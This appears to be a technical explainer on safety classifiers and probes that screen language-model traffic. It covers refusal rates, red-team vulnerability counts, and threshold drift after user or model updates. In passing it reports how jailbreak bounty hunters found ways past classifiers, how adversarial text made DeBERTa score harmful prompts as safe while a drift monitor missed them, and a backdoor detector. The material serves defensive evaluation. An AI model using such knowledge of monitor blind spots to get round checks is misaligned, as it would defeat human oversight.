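Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that protect Anthropic's models against requests for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest design has one classifier for requests and another for answers. Its successor uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The other two add a first stage that uses less compute, which is a small language model in one and a probe in the other.

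| System | Traffic sent to a second check | Production traffic refused | Computing cost, oldest design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | – | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for both | – | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small model, then larger classifier | About 10% | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | About 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5 |

For the two systems without a second check, the researchers set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In the system with the small model, they set the larger classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. They set the small model's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to obtain harmful answers. This limits misses and resulted in the 10% escalation rate.

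The escalation rate has a large effect on total compute only if the first stage uses little. The small model uses about a third as much compute as the larger classifier. If a check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit, each exchange takes about 0.43 units on average, with 0.33 for the small model and 0.10 for the larger classifier. Halving the escalation rate would save only about 12% of that total. A probe uses almost no compute, so with 5.5% escalation the total is about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the total with the small model, in line with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

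They also compared the probe with the external classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, with each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through almost as few harmful answers as the larger classifier, but it flagged more of the harmless scientific requests. A classifier that refuses only 0.1% of general conversations can therefore interrupt scientists much more often.

The final system's 0.05% refusal rate and the 2025 system's 0.38% measure different things, although the researchers contrast them and Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the difference an 87% drop. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals compared with an unguarded model, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. If these were a simple count, the 95% interval would be about 0.24% to 0.59%. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries refused during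 a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting the answers. The 2025 system also covered only chemical weapons and had different thresholds.

The 0.073% in the table is a closer comparison because it comes from the older design with thresholds set to 0.1% of WildChat. The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower, but higher than those of the two intermediate systems. Even these differences may come partly from the traffic, because the systems protected different models and the rates for the first three come from their first week in use. The final system clearly used much less computing power, with a similarly low refusal rate.

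### What a refusal rate over all traffic means

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. It is therefore a flag rate, which counts correct refusals as well as false alarms. The table gives four hypothetical ways a system could refuse 500 of one million queries.

| Harmful queries | Correct refusals | False alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
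|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | Undefined | 0.050% |
| 100 | 10 | 490 | 10% | 0.049% |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 450 | 50 | 9% | 0.005% |

When harm is rare, the refusal rate puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, which cannot be much above 0.05% here. The refusal rate puts no useful limit on the detection rate. Refusals can fall because the classifier raises fewer false alarms, misses more harm or receives fewer harmful queries.

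A company could tell these explanations apart by having people read a sample of the refused queries. If 80% were harmless, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.04%. The detection rate is harder to measure because it also requires an estimate of how many harmful queries got through, and those are hidden among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

### What the red-team counts show

To measure security, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for ways around each system. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals below are exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

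| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Single classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but this could easily be chance. If it were just as vulnerable as the oldest design and the 14 vulnerabilities in these two tests fell at random among the 893,000 queries, one or none would fall among the final system's 198,000 queries about 15% of the time.

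Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest design, a result at least this good would occur about 4.5% of the time. The counts are some evidence that the newer designs are more secure, but not enough to rank the three.

These calculations understate the uncertainty. They treat each query as an independent attempt, but one person may send hundreds of queries while working on a single method. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. They counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so a stricter classifier could increase the count.

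The denominator of these rates includes every query from the participants counted, whether or not it led to a harmful answer. The rates are therefore not miss rates, which would be the share of harmful answers that the classifier let through.

### Error rates from Google and OpenAI

With the thresholds chosen by weights, the main probe in the Google DeepMind study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 1.2% of very long ones. It also flagged 6.7% of short harmless prompts about cybersecurity and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. These percentages match 10 of 149 harmless prompts (95% interval 3.7% to 11.9%) and 37 of 431 attacks. The results apply to prompts, so a probe that reads streamed answers could have different error rates.

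OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a second check during streaming. In the two larger models of the GPT-5.6 family, classifiers read the hidden states as the model writes. If they detect signs of harm, the system stops displaying the answer while a separate model checks it, then blocks or resumes it.

OpenAI tested its whole monitoring system on difficult examples from real traffic, internal investigations and synthetic data. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. For the models' answers alone, the figures were 89.7% and 79.8%. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate or the number of examples with these results. The margin of error on 80.6% would be about 8 percentage points with 100 cybersecurity examples and about 3.5 with 500.

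OpenAI also reports that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Better classifiers and lower thresholds could each explain part of this increase. The company acknowledges that the safeguards can cause problems for harmless users, but these users can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. False alarms therefore do less harm, which justifies a larger budget.

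The system card also estimates how often the model's answers break OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI took real conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer for each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate the harassment policy. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, then at this rate even a classifier that caught all harassment would be worth using only if it interrupted fewer than about 0.86% of safe answers.

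## Whether a fixed threshold keeps its false-alarm rate

An operator sets the threshold on past streams and applies it to new ones. If new safe streams score higher than the old ones did, the system interrupts more of them than the budget allows. The conformal guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that old and new safe streams are exchangeable. Three kinds of change can happen after the operator has fixed the threshold:

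- The users or their topics change, so the safe streams are of a different kind.
- The share of harmful streams changes.
- The company updates the generator, which changes the answers and also the hidden states that a probe reads.

### A change in the share of harmful streams

The false-alarm rate depends only on safe streams. If harmful streams become more common but the kinds of safe and harmful streams don't change, a fixed threshold still interrupts the same share of safe streams and catches the same share of harmful ones. Only the flag rate and precision change. The table shows this for the invented classifier B, which detects 80% of harmful streams at a 5% false-alarm rate.

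| Share of harmful streams | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 80% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 80% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 64% |

A wave of harmful requests can therefore exceed a budget on flagged traffic or closer checks without affecting safe users. An operator who raised the threshold to bring the flag rate back to 5.1% would catch a smaller share of the harm when harm was most common. If a missed harm and a false alarm are each as bad as before, an increase in harmful requests is a reason to lower the threshold.

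The kind of traffic often changes along with the share of harmful requests. News about a dangerous chemical may bring in harmful requests and also many harmless questions about the same chemical, which could score higher than ordinary harmless traffic.

### How a rise in scores breaks the budget

Suppose a test has 1,000 safe streams. With a threshold of 2.0, 50 of them set off an alarm, which uses all of a 5% false-alarm budget. Another 50 have a highest score between 1.5 and 2.0. An update to the classifier then raises every safe stream's scores by 0.5. The old threshold now flags 100 safe streams, so the false-alarm rate doubles to 10%.

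The effect on detection depends on the harmful streams' scores. Suppose 620 of these streams scored at least 2.5 before the update, 80 scored between 2.0 and 2.5, and 60 scored between 1.5 and 2.0.

| Situation | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.0 | 5% | 70% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 2.0 | 10% | 76% |
| All scores rise by 0.5, new threshold | 2.5 | 5% | 70% |
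| Only safe scores rise by 0.5 | 2.0 | 10% | 70% |
| Only safe scores rise by 0.5, new threshold | 2.5 | 5% | 62% |

If all scores rise equally, their order stays the same, so AUROC does not change and a threshold of 2.5 restores the original false-alarm and detection rates. If only the safe scores rise, the classifier separates safe from harmful streams less well. The new threshold still restores the false-alarm rate, but detection falls to 62%. The operator needs harmful examples to tell the two cases apart.

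When scores rise, the false-alarm rate usually grows by a larger factor under a stricter budget. If safe scores follow a normal distribution, a rise that increases a 5% false-alarm rate to 10% would increase a 1% rate to about 2.5% and a 0.1% rate to about 0.32%.

### New users and topics

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states, warns that curated collections of harmless instructions can differ substantially from what real users type. A threshold set on such a collection can therefore have a very different false-alarm rate with real users.

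Xiao tested how new material affects a check that compares an AI agent's replies with the records the agent retrieved. After calibration, the check flagged none of the 192 safe replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. On safe replies with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 from Luna (8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a check that flags none of 192 safe replies probably has a true false-alarm rate below about 2%. The calibrated threshold also reduced the number of Luna replies correctly flagged from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, so the operator would have lost most of the detection and still exceeded the budget.

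A fixed threshold does not always lose its false-alarm rate on new data. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) applied thresholds from one collection of safety examples to another, with a target of 5% false positives. The false-positive rate missed the study's criterion in 9 of 16 configurations for a Qwen model and 11 of 16 for SmolVLM2, and it reached 79% in the worst case.

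A classifier's threshold can also become wrong while the classifier still ranks examples well. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector measures how often the model accepts tokens proposed by a smaller model, and treats a low acceptance rate as suspicious. Acceptance is normally lower for summaries than for structured tasks, so a threshold set on structured tasks could flag ordinary summaries. Even so, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.965 on conversations, mathematics problems and programming tasks. The paper recommends keeping the detector and setting its threshold on traffic similar to the deployment's.

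The false-alarm rate can also be lower on new material, as it was for the repetition-loop probes. Detection can change too, as it did for *AERIC*'s probe.

### Keeping a probe after a model update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a company replaces its language model but keeps the old probe and threshold. Their probe gives each user prompt one score, based on the model's average hidden state over the prompt's tokens. They trained it on 4,000 prompts, set the threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, and then ran the same test prompts through the old and the new model.

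They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, in two batches. In the first batch of seven, six updates replaced a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. The seventh replaced the Llama 3 base model with the Llama 3.1 base model. They tested two of these seven updates on two datasets, so the batch gave nine results. The second batch had nine updates, mostly from one instruction-trained version to another. The table shows half of the 18 results.

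| Update | False-alarm rate after ÷ before, 1% budget | Same ratio, 5% budget | Detection, 1% budget | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First batch* | | | | |
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
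| *Second batch* | | | | |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 1.0 | 0.7 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

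With a 1% budget, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine results in the first batch and two of the nine in the second. It fell by more than half in one case, the Mistral Instruct update. The largest increase came from the Mistral base model's update, where the average rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of ratios from many random splits of the test data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages.)

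AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 results. Shire and Kim also applied published criteria under which a probe counts as outdated if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. None of the 18 results met either criterion.

Detection rose in all ten cases where the false-alarm rate doubled. For the Mistral base model, it rose from 40% to 79% after the update, which an operator who tracked only detection would have seen as a large improvement. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts again, detection was 35%, lower than before the update, so the apparent improvement came entirely from flagging more prompts.

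The Mistral Instruct update could be harder to notice in use. The probe missed almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts, but users sending safe prompts would have had fewer interruptions and so no reason to complain.

With the looser 5% budget, the ratios were mostly closer to 1, as in the normal-distribution example, but the old threshold was still unreliable. The Mistral base model's ratio was 5.2, so the probe would flag about a quarter of safe prompts.

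### What the updates did to the scores

To find out how scores had changed, Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores of the safe prompts to match the new mean and standard deviation. In the second batch, this predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 measurements, taken at several layers of each model. Matching only the mean did so in 46. Scores therefore often rose by a roughly constant amount, as in the invented example, but some updates also widened or narrowed the spread of scores. In the 22 measurements where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, matching both was accurate in 17 and matching only the mean in nine.

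The false-alarm rate can also change for some users even when the overall rate changes little. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged only 1.2 times as many safe prompts overall, but 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are worded to sound harmful.

The kind of training may affect the false-alarm rate more than the amount. Shire and Kim trained copies of the Mistral base model on general instructions or on safety examples. After 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after general training. Longer training did not increase the error. They suggest that safety training moves safe prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, but each result comes from a single training run.

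It is unclear how often an ordinary product update would cause such failures. Most of them occurred in the first batch, where instruction-trained models replaced base models, but few companies would make that change while keeping the same probe. In two of the three failures in the second batch, the text around the user's prompt had changed along with the model. When the probe read only the last position of the input, no update in the second batch doubled the false-alarm rate, and the Llama instruct update at least halved it. That comparison also used newly chosen layers, so the reading position may not be the only cause of the difference.

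Updating the generator also changes the answers that a streaming probe scores, even if user prompts stay the same. An operator can run stored safe answers through the new model, although it might not have written them. Generating new answers to stored safe prompts is more realistic, but someone has to check that those answers are safe. A separate guard model does not read the generator's hidden states, so an update affects it only through the new text.

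### Detecting a change from the scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses a harm classifier's scores to look for changes in the traffic, without needing labels for new traffic. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set of scores from safe prompts. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 90% of the reference scores are at most 0.2, but only 60% of the latest scores are, the statistic is at least 0.30.

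The monitor has its own threshold and false alarms. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 sequences of safe prompts, recorded the largest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values. The main experiment had 800 runs with four harm classifiers. Each sequence had 500 safe prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks.

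In 694 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching safe sequence. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after about 40 new prompts on average. The monitor raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of the safe sequences, depending on the classifier. These figures measure the monitor's performance, not how well the classifiers recognise harm.

The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all safe, so the monitor may have detected only an increase in the share of harmful traffic. As the invented classifier B shows, that change alone does not affect the false-alarm rate. An alarm from this monitor is therefore a reason to examine the traffic, but not enough to justify a new threshold.

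The monitor can also miss an important change. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with added text designed to make one classifier, DeBERTa, score them as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of them had scores like those of safe prompts. In a simulation with less extreme changes, the new kind of traffic had to make up about 20% of the total for the monitor to detect it 80% of the time.

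The monitor's false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when Leong replaced the safe prompts from a single dataset with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

### Adjusting the threshold without new labels

After a model update, an operator can check the false-alarm rate directly by running stored safe prompts through the new model and counting the alarms. Shire and Kim tested this on 156 measurements from the first batch, covering several layers of each model. The count detected 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. The AUROC criteria detected only 2% of those changes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the stored prompts detected 97%, but cleared only 54% of the rest because it also responds to changes that hardly affect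 the highest scores.

In the nine results of the first batch, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored safe prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Smaller calibration sets can produce larger errors. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset a probe's threshold on 100 safe prompts after fine-tuning a Llama model. With a 5% target, the false-alarm rates on new safe prompts ranged from 4% to 9%, a spread that sampling error alone could produce with so few prompts.

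Stored prompts work after a model update as long as the users stay the same, but if the users change, the prompts represent the old traffic. Leong tried to adapt old labelled examples to new traffic by giving more weight to those that resembled it. The weights came from a second model trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones.

A conformal method then uses the weighted examples to set a cut-off and gives each prompt a set of possible labels: safe, harmful, both or neither. The system decides only if the set contains exactly one label. Leong measured *coverage*, the share of prompts whose correct label is in the set, against a target of 90%. The table shows the results for paraphrased harmful prompts.

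| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After it, old cut-off | After it, adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

The adjustment helped only DeBERTa. For the other three classifiers, the second model separated old from new prompts perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the weighting had almost no effect. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers made old and new prompts harder to separate. For published jailbreaks, this raised coverage from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma.

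Coverage does not measure how many safe prompts the system would block or how much harm it would catch. A system that gives every prompt both labels has 100% coverage and never makes a decision. For DeBERTa on published jailbreaks, the adjustment raised coverage to 98.5%, higher than before the change, but Leong did not measure how often prompts received both labels. All the calibration examples were safe and all the new prompts were harmful, so the test does not show whether the method keeps to a false-alarm budget.

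### Recalibrating on live traffic

New traffic represents current users, but it isn't labelled as safe or harmful. An operator could still set the threshold to flag a fixed share of all traffic, the budget. The false-alarm rate then stays close to the budget as long as harmful streams make up a much smaller share of traffic than that.

The method fails when the share of prompts that are harmful rises. Shire and Kim tested a version that flags the same share of traffic after an update as before it. When 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its target. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the false-alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target on one dataset, and detection fell to between 21% and 23%.

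The loss follows from arithmetic. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a probe that catches 40% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of safe ones will flag about 1.4% of all traffic. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the probe may still flag only 1.4% of traffic, it can catch at most 1.4/5, or 28%, of harmful prompts, even with no false alarms. At 25% harmful traffic, the limit is below 6%, and the measured detection rates on that dataset were 4% to 5%.

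Using the classifier's own verdicts to select safe traffic causes the opposite error. Suppose an operator has 1,000 safe streams, discards the 50 that the classifier flags, and sets a new threshold that flags 5% of the remaining 950. The new threshold flags 47 of the 950 and all 50 discarded streams, so the actual false-alarm rate is 9.7%. Repeating the procedure would raise the rate further. The discarded streams can make up much of some kinds of traffic. In Leong's mixture of presumably harmless prompts, DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe.

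Human reviewers can avoid both errors without reading the whole sample. With 10,000 randomly chosen streams and a 1% budget, the threshold may flag about 100 safe ones. Reviewers can sort the streams by each stream's highest score, read from the top and stop at the 101st safe stream. The threshold then goes just above that stream's score. If they find 60 harmful streams on the way, they have read 161 streams instead of 10,000. The generator has to finish the sampled answers out of the user's sight, because if an answer stops at the first alarm, reviewers can't tell how high its score would have gone.

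This procedure restores the false-alarm rate for current traffic, but the operator still has to check whether detection has fallen. Reviewers will find few harmful streams below the new threshold unless they read a very large sample. The operator can use stored harmful examples to test whether the classifier still catches the kinds of harm it caught before. Testing it on new kinds requires new examples, for instance from red-teaming. If detection has fallen too far, the operator must either accept more false alarms or improve the classifier.
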